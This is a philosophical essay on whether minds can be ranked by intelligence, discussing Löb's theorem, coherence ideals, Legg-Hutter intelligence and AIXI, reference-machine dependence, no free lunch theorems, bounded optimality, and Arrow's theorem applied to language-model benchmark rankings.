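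In 1955 Martin Löb proved a related result about individual statements. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who reasons entirely within a theory T might want to establish in advance that if T proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it already proves the conjecture. The same holds for every other statement.

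Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose that T does not prove Goldbach's conjecture. Then adding the negation of the conjecture to T gives a consistent theory U. Now suppose that T proves "if T proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true". U proves this too, and since U also contains the negation of the conjecture, it proves that T does not prove the conjecture. This is equivalent to U being consistent, so U would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

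These theorems don't give a reasoner any positive reason to doubt itself. T may be perfectly sound, and someone outside it may have good grounds for thinking so. We can write those grounds into a stronger theory by adding an axiom, but the stronger theory then has the same limitation:

- T₀ = T
- T₁ = T₀ plus "T₀ is consistent"
- T₂ = T₁ plus "T₁ is consistent"

and so on. If the axioms of T are true, every statement we add is true as well, so no contradiction ever appears. Each theory proves everything that the one before it proves and at least one truth more. We can even combine all of them into a single theory, but it can't prove its own consistency either, so the sequence starts again.

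Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939. He showed that by continuing past the infinite stages, we can prove every true statement of the form "all numbers pass a certain mechanical check." Goldbach's conjecture has this form. But there are many ways to describe the infinite stages to a program, and choosing one that leads to a proof of a given statement can be as hard as finding out whether the statement is true.

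Theories of arithmetic are therefore like Putnam's predictors, because each can be improved on. If a theory has true axioms that a program can list, and includes enough arithmetic, then another such theory proves everything it proves and more. Gödel's theorem would not apply to a mind that knew every truth of arithmetic, but only because no program could list axioms that yield exactly those truths. Such a mind would be uncomputable, which is also how Solomonoff's predictor avoids Putnam's argument.

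### Logical omniscience and the drugged coffee

Philosophers call a thinker logically omniscient if it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Many also think an ideal thinker's degrees of belief should be coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Coherence requires complete certainty about every logical truth, however complicated. The post *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* points out that no computable function gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0.

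A logically omniscient mind, like a mind that knew every truth, would have nothing left to deduce. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz concludes that "reasoning is a sign of cognitive imperfection". On this view, proving theorems well is a strength in minds like ours, but a perfect mind would not need to do it.

An ideal can still be an ideal even if humans can't reach it. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, raises a different worry, that coherence sometimes seems to be the wrong thing to aim at. In his example, you prove a theorem of logic after having coffee with your friend Jocko. You have checked the proof several times, and your palms are sweaty with excitement. A trusted colleague then tells you that Jocko has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of people prone to reasoning errors, and the only effect they notice is unusually sweaty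 palms.

You should surely become less confident in your theorem, even if you happen to be among the immune 1%. But if the proof is correct, the theorem is a truth of logic, and coherence requires you to be certain of it. Christensen identifies three ideals that conflict here: your beliefs should respect logic, they should fit your evidence (including evidence about yourself), and your confidence in a conclusion should reflect how reliable you think your reasoning is.

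Christensen argues that an ideal thinker can't avoid the problem by knowing that she never makes mistakes, because reasoning perfectly is different from having evidence that one does. A thinker who has never made a mistake could still make her first one today. Nor can she establish her reliability by proving 10,000 theorems and counting each as a success because she has proved it, which would be like checking a car's fuel gauge against its own reading.

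A thinker who can't rule out an error in her reasoning about a theorem falls short of one ideal whatever she does. If she is certain of the theorem, her confidence does not reflect the possibility of a mistake. If she is uncertain, she fails to respect logic. Christensen compares this to Murphy's law, that if something can go wrong, it will, because the mere possibility of a mistake is enough to make her thinking imperfect.

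She cannot avoid this problem by never thinking about her own reliability. Christensen compares such a thinker to someone who is certain that it is four o'clock because it has never occurred to him that his watch might be wrong. An omniscient being might satisfy all three ideals, though Christensen does not commit to this. If only an omniscient being can, then flawless reasoning requires omniscience, though it had seemed a more modest ideal.

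### Should the ideal thinker ignore the warning?

Declan Smithies argues that ideal rationality requires certainty about logic. On his view, everyone always has a justification for being certain of any logical truth, even after learning that a drug may have impaired their reasoning. But ordinary people reason too unreliably to use that justification properly, so their certainty would not be well founded, and it makes sense for them to become less confident. An ideal thinker could use it properly and would stay certain.

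This restores a single ideal, but it means that an ideal thinker who hears that 99% of people in her position are impaired should conclude that she is fine. Her only ground is the proof that this news gives her reason to doubt. Smithies can reply that a correct proof is an excellent ground. But it is hard to see why the proof should also count as evidence that she escaped the drug, since most of the people who drank it would think they had correct proofs too.

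Michael Titelbaum reaches a similar conclusion from a principle many philosophers accept, that it is irrational to hold a belief you think is irrational. Suppose your situation requires you to believe a theorem, but misleading evidence also makes it rational to think that this belief is irrational. Keeping both beliefs would violate the principle, and giving up the theorem would mean not believing what your situation requires. Titelbaum concludes that such a case is impossible, and that false beliefs about what rationality requires are never rational. So when two equally capable people disagree, whichever one judged the evidence correctly should stick to that judgement.

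Christensen later questioned this principle, arguing in *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* that there are good reasons to doubt rules that forbid such combinations of beliefs. If he is right, misleading evidence might leave someone with a rational belief that she rationally thinks is irrational.

Smithies and Titelbaum are right that the quality of the original reasoning matters. Christensen agrees. In his example, Cherry reasons flawlessly, while Kelly reaches the same conclusion through bad reasoning. They have the same modest reasons for self-doubt, but Cherry's confidence is still more rational. This doesn't show that Cherry should be completely certain, though, and neither Smithies nor Titelbaum seems to have explained why evidence about her reliability should make no difference to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses an eyewitness who learns that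 eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, and notes that there are no obvious general rules for settling such conflicts.

### When is it better to be closer to an ideal?

Christensen compares rational ideals to efficiency in cars. Perfect efficiency is impossible, but other things being equal, a more efficient car is better. Julia Staffel has studied when being more coherent is similarly better. Suppose Ann is 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 50% confident that it won't. These figures are incoherent because they add up to 120%. If she lowers each by five points, to 65% and 45%, she is still incoherent, but less so.

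The change helps Ann in two ways. With her original confidence, she would have paid £1.20 for a pair of bets sure to return exactly £1, and now she would pay only £1.10. Her beliefs also become more accurate whether or not it rains. One common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared gaps between each degree of belief and the truth (1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false). By this measure, Ann's inaccuracy falls from 0.34 to 0.325 if it rains, and from 0.74 to 0.725 if it doesn't. Staffel (2019), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, argues that if we measure the distance to coherence in a suitable way, reducing incoherence can improve accuracy in every possible world. She concludes that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better at guiding action.

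Ann's accuracy depends on how she becomes more coherent. She could also become perfectly coherent by being 10% confident of rain and 90% confident of no rain. If it then rained, her inaccuracy would be 1.62, nearly five times what it was at the start.

Imitating an ideal thinker can also backfire. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a professor who is the best person to review a book but would never get round to writing the review. An ideal professor would accept the invitation and write it, but this one should decline. Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, argues that the same problem arises with rules for forming beliefs. When an ideal thinker learns some evidence, the standard rule is that her new confidence in a hypothesis should equal her earlier confidence in the hypothesis and the evidence together, divided by her earlier confidence in the evidence. If Bob is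 20% confident that his barometer will fall but mistakenly 30% confident that it will fall and it will rain, the rule would make him 150% confident of rain once the barometer falls. An ideal thinker would never get this result, because her starting figures would be coherent.

Different improvements can also conflict. Thorstad argues in *Accuracy and Coherence* that, beyond a certain point, changing how we think to make our judgements more accurate often makes them less coherent. For example, if we use the most accurate shortcut available for each kind of question, the answers might not fit together.

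Moving closer to an ideal in one respect is therefore safe if nothing else gets worse, as when Ann lowers both her figures slightly. But it can make a thinker worse overall if the ideal rule depends on another perfection the thinker lacks, as with Bob, or if the thinker has to sacrifice something more important. For example, someone who stays certain of a correct theorem after hearing about Jocko's drug is more coherent than someone who hesitates, but probably less rational.

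Ranking learners by how close they are to Solomonoff's predictor, which he called a "gold standard", faces a further difficulty. The weights in the later version depend on the choice of a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Sterkenburg shows that for any computable predictor, we can choose a machine and limits on its running time so that the predictor counts as an approximation of the ideal. Defenders often answer that the choice matters less as data accumulate, because different versions converge on the same predictions. But Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that computable approximations do not converge in this way, so defenders cannot appeal to both convergence and approximation.

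So we can't rank minds by their closeness to perfection until we choose which ideal matters and how to measure the distance to it. Even for coherence alone, Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares several measures and finds some more suitable than others. And once we have a measure, the mind closer to the ideal may still be worse. If it rains, Ann's original forecast was much better than the perfectly coherent forecast of 10% and 90%, so we should compare forecasts with the weather to find out who forecasts better.

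## Is there a most intelligent possible agent?

We can judge a mind by how much it achieves rather than by how closely it follows an ideal of reasoning. Legg and Hutter (2006) took this approach in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* because they wanted one measure that would suit a person, a monkey and a learning program. Most of the definitions of intelligence they collected from well-known psychologists describe something that pursues a goal in surroundings it does not fully know. They summarize intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

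### Legg-Hutter intelligence

To turn this into a number, Legg and Hutter borrowed a model from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment gives the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's only goal is to collect reward, but that covers many ordinary goals, since one environment may reward checkmate and another may reward finding the way out of a maze. The agent's score is

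Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- Υ(π), or upsilon of π, is the policy's Legg-Hutter intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a program can compute and that never pays out more than 1 in total. An environment may involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities.
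- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program for μ on a chosen reference machine, a computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with every extra digit.

For example, an environment with a three-digit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a ten-digit program has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that expects a reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.4 in the more complex one gains 0.1 from the first and only about 0.0004 from the second.

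Some environments have to count more than others, because infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think preferring simple hypotheses is part of intelligence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

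The score puts simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A basic learner that records which actions have paid off scores higher than the random agent, and a version that considers the last two turns instead of one scores higher still. Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually hard to prove which of two more complex agents is more intelligent.

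Any such score also depends on how much weight early and late rewards get. In another of their examples, the environment rewards an agent whenever it outputs 1. One agent outputs 0 or 1 at random. Another outputs 0 for 100 turns, 1 for the next 4,900, and 0 or 1 at random after that. The random agent is ahead after 100 turns and behind after 5,000, but in the long run both average the same reward per turn. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing weights by capping the total reward in each environment, which makes the timing of rewards part of the environment. Most later work discounts future rewards instead.

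### AIXI

Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts with the same weights over environments, much as Solomonoff's predictor starts with weights over hypotheses, and revises them with experience. Before each action it considers every possible sequence of actions and responses, assumes that it will keep choosing well, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It doesn't need a separate instruction to explore, because the expected reward for trying an unfamiliar lever already includes the later benefits of anything useful it might learn.

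AIXI ranks first almost by definition, because an agent's score is its expected reward under the weighting, and AIXI is the agent that maximises it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, says that AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average. So if we accept the weighting, there is a most intelligent possible agent, although other policies may tie with it.

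No computer could run AIXI, however. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that no program's guesses about AIXI's next action are even guaranteed to become correct eventually. The difficulty is that AIXI can take either of two actions if they have exactly the same expected reward, but it is very hard to find out whether they do. An agent that settles for an action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem, and a program can approximate such an agent.

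Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that computable policies can get as close to AIXI's score as we like. A program can store AIXI's moves for enough turns that the remaining rewards hardly matter. But no computable policy reaches the top score, and for each one there is another that scores higher. So there is no most intelligent agent that a computer could run, just as there is no largest number below 1. The exception is when agents have a fixed lifetime, because a finite table of moves is then enough to reach the top score.

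AIXI considers only computable environments, and because it is itself uncomputable, none of them contains an AIXI. It therefore can't treat itself as part of its surroundings or reason correctly about a rival of the same kind. Genewein and colleagues report that work from 2025 extends the theory to agents that can do both.

### Why no agent is best in every environment

Suppose an agent's first move is to go left or right. In one environment, going left leads to a reward of 1 on every later turn, and going right leads to no reward ever again. In the other, the directions are swapped. Leike, who takes the example from Hutter, calls the two outcomes heaven and hell.

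| First move | Left leads to heaven | Right leads to heaven |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 per turn | 0 per turn |
| Go right | 0 per turn | 1 per turn |
| Toss a coin | ½ per turn on average | ½ per turn on average |

Each direction, left or right, is best in one environment and worst in the other. Intelligence doesn't help the agent choose, because it has to move before it has observed anything that distinguishes the two environments. After one turn it knows which environment it is in, but it can't go back.

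We could lower our standard and ask only that no other policy dominate the agent's policy. Researchers call such a policy Pareto optimal, which means the same as maximal. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Legg and Hutter listed this among AIXI's merits. But Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments.

Their proof starts by supposing that policy B dominates policy A. Then B must do better than A in some environment, so there is a history after which they act differently. Suppose A goes left and B goes right. Another environment can reproduce that history and then send the agent to heaven if it goes left and to hell if it goes right. A does better than B in this environment, so B does not dominate A. The environment is computable even if A is not, because its program only needs to contain one finite history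 and one action.

Dominance therefore ranks no policy above another. Every policy is maximal, including AIXI, a policy that tosses a coin on every turn, and one that never does anything, and none is greatest. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) still lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's properties, which is correct, but every other policy has this property too.

Putnam's argument about predictors had the opposite result, that another predictor always dominated. The results differ because Belot counted only whether a predictor eventually stops making mistakes, so early errors don't affect the result. Here every reward counts, and one early move can be impossible to undo.

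### How the reference machine changes the ranking

If dominance can't rank agents, the ranking must come from the weights, which depend on the reference machine. Müller shows how large this effect can be in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results, the shortest program that prints the sequence on an ordinary computer will almost certainly be about a million digits long. But another computer could be built to print that sequence when given the program "0" and, when a program starts with "1", to run the rest of it as the ordinary computer would. This computer can still run every program, but on it the random sequence is as simple as any sequence can be, because a one-digit program prints it.

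For prediction this matters little. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, and a predictor can recover from them. An agent may not recover. Leike and Hutter illustrate this with a version of the score that discounts future rewards and counts a reward of 1 on every turn as 1 overall. Take an environment in which the first move *a* leads to heaven and the first move *b* leads to hell. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment 0.999 of the weight and shares the other 0.001 among all environments in the usual way. A policy's new score is then

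- 0.999 + 0.001 × its old score, if it starts with *a*
- 0.001 × its old score, if it starts with *b*.

Suppose a capable agent with an old score of 0.9 starts with *b*, and a dull one with an old score of 0.2 starts with *a*. The capable agent now scores 0.0009 and the dull one scores 0.9992. No policy that makes a definite first move scores between 0.001 and 0.999. Swapping heaven and hell reverses the agents' ranking again.

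The same construction works against AIXI. Once we know the first move of an AIXI that uses one reference machine, we can test it with another machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where that move leads to hell. AIXI then scores close to 0, while an agent that starts differently scores close to 1.

We can also keep the test fixed and change AIXI's own machine. Leike and Hutter do this with what they call a dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever of a slot machine, and add an environment that behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture of environments until the agent deviates from the policy, then gives it zero reward forever. If this environment has 100 times the weight of the usual mixture, AIXI is about 99% confident that pulling the right lever would end all reward, so it expects less than 0.01 from trying it. It keeps pulling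 the left lever as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if the right lever would pay much more.

Experience doesn't weaken AIXI's belief in this threat, because the new environment and the usual mixture predict exactly the same observations as long as AIXI obeys the policy. If the policy correctly predicts only every third digit of a sequence, AIXI will do the same, so it will perform worse than random guessing. If the policy is one of the worst on the original test, AIXI will score close to the minimum.

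Dogmatic weights can also raise an agent's score. If the test itself uses them, disobeying the chosen policy almost always leads to hell, so the policy scores nearly as high as any policy can. Leike and Hutter conclude that for every computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it a score very close to the maximum. Hutter once wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". In his paper with Leike, he instead treats it as a relative theory of intelligence. This seems right, because AIXI is the most intelligent agent when the test uses its own reference machine, but may not be when the test uses another.

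### Can we find a natural reference machine?

The obvious reply is that these machines are contrived and that we should use a natural one. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2006 that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. For this reply to work, we need a definition of "simple" or "natural" that doesn't itself depend on a choice of machine.

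Müller tried to measure how natural a computer is by asking how hard it is for other computers to imitate. His strange computer can imitate the ordinary one if we put a "1" in front of each program, but the ordinary computer can imitate the strange one only if we supply the whole million-digit sequence. We could then feed random digits to a computer and note which other computers it goes on to imitate. If this random walk settled into a pattern of visiting some computers more often than others, we could use the frequencies to measure how natural each computer is.

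The walk never settles. Müller found an endless series of computers, each very likely to lead to the next, so the walk may wander off along it and never return. He compares this to a computer virus that keeps making slightly modified copies of itself. He also argues that every other attempt will fail, because renaming a machine's outputs changes which sequences count as simple, and nothing in the mathematics favours one set of names over another. We could still choose a machine for some other reason, such as how well it suits the physical world. But we would then be measuring success in worlds we think resemble ours, which is a narrower idea than intelligence in general.

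Another proposal is to limit the length of the compiler, which is the number of extra digits one machine needs to run another machine's programs. Requiring short compilers in both directions would exclude Müller's strange computer, but not every dogmatic machine. With the 100-to-1 weights above, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra digits to run ordinary programs. The compiler in the other direction has to describe the policy, which takes few digits if the policy is "do nothing". Leike and Hutter add that we would still have to choose the machine from which to measure the compilers.

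The choice of machine matters more than Genewein and colleagues suggest. They mention the common view that it is irrelevant in the limit because a compiler has a fixed length, though they allow that it may matter in practice. A fixed length means that the weights change by no more than a fixed factor, but a fixed factor was enough to reverse the ranking in the example with heaven and hell.

### Learning to act well in the end

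We could instead look for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the choice of reference machine. An agent's shortfall at each turn is the difference between the most reward any policy could expect from then on and the reward the agent can expect from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over time does so, which allows it to keep making mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

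Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI fails even the weak test because it stops exploring too soon. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp passes if it does not look too far ahead. It explores whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, and this threshold falls over time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends adding exploration to AIXI, for example by Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampling agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were in that environment, and then picks again.

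In 2015 Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a later agent, Inq, that achieves it if future rewards lose value at a constant rate. The earlier result seems to apply only to agents that never choose at random, and Inq sometimes chooses at random.

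These guarantees require extensive exploration. Trying something new now and then is not enough, because some features of an environment might be discoverable only at ever longer intervals. Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must, with probability 1, either bring about any given event or lose the ability to do so. The proof assumes only that the agent can't secure almost perfect rewards for ever. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues also propose a more cautious agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, but it isn't guaranteed to do as well as possible.

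The guarantees also don't account for how the agent reached its current situation. Once it has fallen into a trap where every action earns nothing, all its actions are equally good, so it counts as optimal. The guarantees don't cover early performance either, even over the first million years. Leike gives an example in which a safe lever pays slightly less than the maximum and one unknown lever among many others pays the maximum. With 100 other levers and a safe reward of 0.99, an agent that sticks to the safe lever falls 1 point short of the maximum over 100 turns. An agent that uses Thompson sampling falls about 50 points short while it searches. Only the searching agent is sure to act optimally in the end, but the other agent does better if there are only 100 turns.

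Leike proves a more useful result for environments in which agents can recover from their mistakes. If an agent in such an environment learns to act optimally, the share of the available reward it misses shrinks towards zero, under some conditions on how it discounts the future. Without such an assumption about the environment, it remains hard to say what a best agent would be. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to goals other than reward, also says that objective guarantees are difficult to prove for agents meant to succeed in almost any environment.

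### Does intelligence belong to the software?

Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) thinks the trouble with AIXI comes from a deeper mistake. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* compares the idea of an intelligent program to Descartes's idea of a mind separate from the body. A program does nothing until some hardware interprets it, and different hardware may interpret it differently. A file that plays chess on one computer may be gibberish on another. So a claim about how well a program performs is incomplete unless it mentions the hardware.

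This is a fair objection to ranking programs, but it is less damaging to Legg and Hutter's formula. Their π is a complete rule for what the agent does after every history, rather than a program, so running the same program on different hardware gives a different π with its own score. The reference machine, which is separate from the agent's hardware, determines how much each environment counts. Changing the reference machine could move an agent from the top of the ranking to the bottom, even if the agent and its hardware stayed exactly the same.

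Bennett proposes an objective standard in place of AIXI's. He uses a vocabulary of facts about the world to describe what a physical system can register and do. A task consists of some inputs and the correct outputs, and a policy is a constraint on the outputs. Many policies may fit the examples a learner has seen, and the learner should choose the weakest, meaning the one compatible with the most statements in the vocabulary. Bennett argues that if all tasks are equally likely, no other way of choosing lets the learner learn from fewer examples. By this standard, an agent reaches the upper limit of intelligence for a given task when it uses the weakest correct policy and the vocabulary that allows the weakest policies.

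Bennett defends the assumption that all tasks are equally likely by saying that any other distribution would favour some goals over others. But treating tasks as equally likely is also a weighting, and it depends on how we divide them up. If the tasks are chess and draughts, chess gets half the weight, but if we count playing chess as White and as Black separately, it gets two thirds. Bennett's standard also describes the best way to approach each task, not one agent that is best overall, and he accepts that no real system could meet it because real vocabularies are finite. I don't think his standard removes the choice that made AIXI's standard relative.

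### The no free lunch theorem

Equal weights can also imply that no way of learning is better than any other. David Wolpert proved results of this kind, called no free lunch theorems, in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready.

In a toy case, a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and predicts the third. One learner always predicts that the second digit will repeat, and another always predicts the opposite. There are eight possible sequences.

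| Digits seen | Possible sequences | Repeater is right in | Contrary learner is right in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 01 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 10 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 11 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

Each learner is right in four sequences out of eight. Any other learner would be too, because whatever first two digits it has seen, the third is 0 in one of the two remaining sequences and 1 in the other. The same argument works for longer sequences. Wolpert and Macready proved a similar result for methods that search for the highest point of an unknown landscape. Averaged over all possible landscapes, any two methods that never check the same place twice do equally well.

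The usual reply is that our world does not look like a uniform draw from all possible worlds. Most long sequences have no pattern, and fewer than one in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten digits shorter than the sequence. But our world has patterns, such as seasons, orbits and inherited traits, and learners that expect patterns have done well.

If all continuations are equally likely, past success is no evidence about the future, and nobody has a reason to expect bread to nourish them tomorrow. It therefore seems reasonable to reject that assumption, although the theorem shows that we need some assumption about the world before we can call one learner better than another.

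Legg and Hutter's preference for simplicity is one such assumption, but ranking agents also requires a suitable reference machine. For agents with a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which every policy gets the same score. For each environment that rewards going left, the machine includes an equally weighted copy that rewards going right, and it does the same for every later move. The advantages of any policy therefore cancel out, as they do in the toy case.

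### The best program for a finite machine

In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian asked the more modest question of which program would do best on a given machine, for a given goal and a given set of environments with known probabilities. They called such a program bounded optimal.

Every finite machine has a best possible program. A machine with room for ten binary digits, for example, can hold only 1,024 different programs. Each has some expected level of success, and because the number of programs is finite, at least one must have the highest, though several may tie. Without a limit on program length, there is no best computable agent, because a longer program can always improve on a shorter one.

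The time a program takes to compute counts against it. Russell and Subramanian used the example of an automatic mail sorter. Suppose one program reads 95% of addresses correctly but needs two seconds per letter, while another reads 80% correctly in half a second (these figures are invented). If every letter must leave the belt within a second, the less accurate program is better. On a machine three times as fast, the more accurate program finishes in time and is better. This also addresses Bennett's worry about hardware, because the best program is defined only for a given machine.

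Knowing that a best program exists doesn't tell us how to find it. The number of different programs that fit in a gigabyte of memory has over two billion digits. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard, which a program meets if it would match the best one when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor. Which program is best also depends on the environments and the goal. The best mail sorter would be poor at chess, and a program that did both might do neither as well as a specialist of the same size.

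### What physics limits

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 how much computing a kilogram of matter could do. A theorem of Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin shows that a physical system's energy limits how quickly it can move from one distinguishable state to another. Converting the whole kilogram into energy would yield about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. If the matter fills a litre, it can store about 10³¹ bits. Lloyd's computer would be impractical because it would run at around a billion degrees.

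If a litre of matter can be in only finitely many distinguishable states, then by Russell and Subramanian's argument there is a best way to arrange it as a mind for any given environments and goal. Lloyd's figures don't show what that arrangement is or how well it would do. They also don't set a single limit for all minds, because a larger mass could do more, although signals between its parts would still travel no faster than light.

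Raw speed achieves less than we might expect. Suppose Lloyd's computer tries to solve a puzzle by checking every combination of yes-or-no choices, with one operation per check. It could check all combinations of about 168 choices in a second, and of about 193 in a year. A cleverer method might solve the same puzzle on an ordinary laptop, but we can't determine whether such a method exists from a bound on operations per second.

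Genewein and colleagues list other physical limits, including Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase information. They warn that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible. Some obstacles have little to do with computing. If a mind can't simulate an experiment accurately enough, it has to run the experiment and wait for the result, however fast it thinks.

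## When can two minds be ranked?

Mind A scores 9 at proving theorems and 3 at finding a way home, and mind B scores 5 and 8, so neither dominates the other. To rank them overall, we have to decide how much each task counts, and the scores don't determine that. With equal weights, B leads by 6.5 to 6. If theorems get a weight of 0.7 and finding a way home gets 0.3, A leads by 7.2 to 5.9. The two tie at about 6.3 when theorems get a weight of 5/9, and A leads at any higher weight.

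### What could justify a weighting?

One justification for a weighting is the purpose it serves. A mathematics department has good reason to put nearly all the weight on theorems, which would be a mistake for a party lost in a forest. But this only makes A the better colleague and B the better guide, not either of them more intelligent.

Another way to set the weights is by how often each task comes up. If a mind has to find its way home eight times for every theorem it has to prove, the weights are 8/9 and 1/9, and B leads by about 7.7 to 3.7. But a homing pigeon and a logician meet different problems, partly because each tends to seek out what it is good at. A and B could easily each lead on the mix of tasks in its own life.

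We could also ask a panel of judges. Suppose one judge gives theorems a weight of 0.9 and two others give them 0.5. The average weight is about 0.63, which puts A ahead. But two of the three judges rank B first, so B wins a majority vote. A panel helps only if the judges agree closely enough that the method of combining their opinions doesn't matter.

Weighted totals also depend on the scale used for each task, as squaring the theorem scores showed, so it may seem safer to keep only the ranking of the minds on each task. We can then treat each task as a voter.

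### Majority votes and Arrow's theorem

With only two minds and three tasks, a majority vote works well if no scores are tied. With three minds it can fail. Suppose E, F and G finish in these orders:

| Task | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | E | F | G |
| Finding a way home | F | G | E |
| Recognising faces | G | E | F |

Mind E beats mind F on two tasks out of three, and F beats mind G on two out of three. But G also beats E on two out of three, so ranking them by the majority of tasks is circular. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785.

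In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains his conditions for elections. Applied to minds, they say that a rule for combining the orders on each task should meet these requirements:

- It works for every possible combination of orders.
- It always produces an overall order, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
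- If one mind beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
- No single task is a dictator, meaning that the overall order always follows it whenever it separates two minds.
- Whether E ranks above F overall depends only on how E and F compare on each task, and not on how any third mind does.

Arrow's theorem states that if there are at least three minds and a finite number of tasks, no rule meets all five.

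The proof uses the pattern in the table. A group of tasks prevails if the overall ranking puts one mind above another whenever every task in the group does. By the third condition, the group of all the tasks prevails. Suppose we split any prevailing group into two parts, where the tasks in one part give the order E, F, G, the tasks in the other give G, E, F, and all tasks outside the group give F, G, E. Both parts put E above F, so E is above F overall. If E is also above G overall, then the part that gives E, F, G has prevailed alone, because every other task puts G above E. If E is not above G, then G is at least level with E and therefore above F, and only the part that gives G, E, F puts G above F. So in either case one part has prevailed alone for one pair of minds, and a further step shows that it then does so for every pair. We can therefore keep splitting the prevailing group until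 it contains a single task, and that task is a dictator.

Cycles also occur with real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied the results of 23 language models, now a few generations old, on exam questions in 57 subjects. They treated criteria such as accuracy, speed and brevity as the voters, though they note that tasks could be voters too. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Searching through sets of three criteria, they found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

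A common way to avoid cycles is to average each model's ranks on measures such as accuracy and speed, but this breaks Arrow's last condition. On world history questions, Claude-3-Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 in a field of 15 models. Gordienko and colleagues then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so only Claude-3-Opus lost a place on speed. This moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude-3-Opus overall, although neither model's answers had changed.

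Cycles can be rare despite Arrow's theorem. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of models, criteria and subjects, majority voting produced a consistent order about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random orders. The figure was 100% with three measures of accuracy and 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Cycles become rarer as the criteria agree more, so how often they occur when ranking minds depends largely on whether minds that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others.

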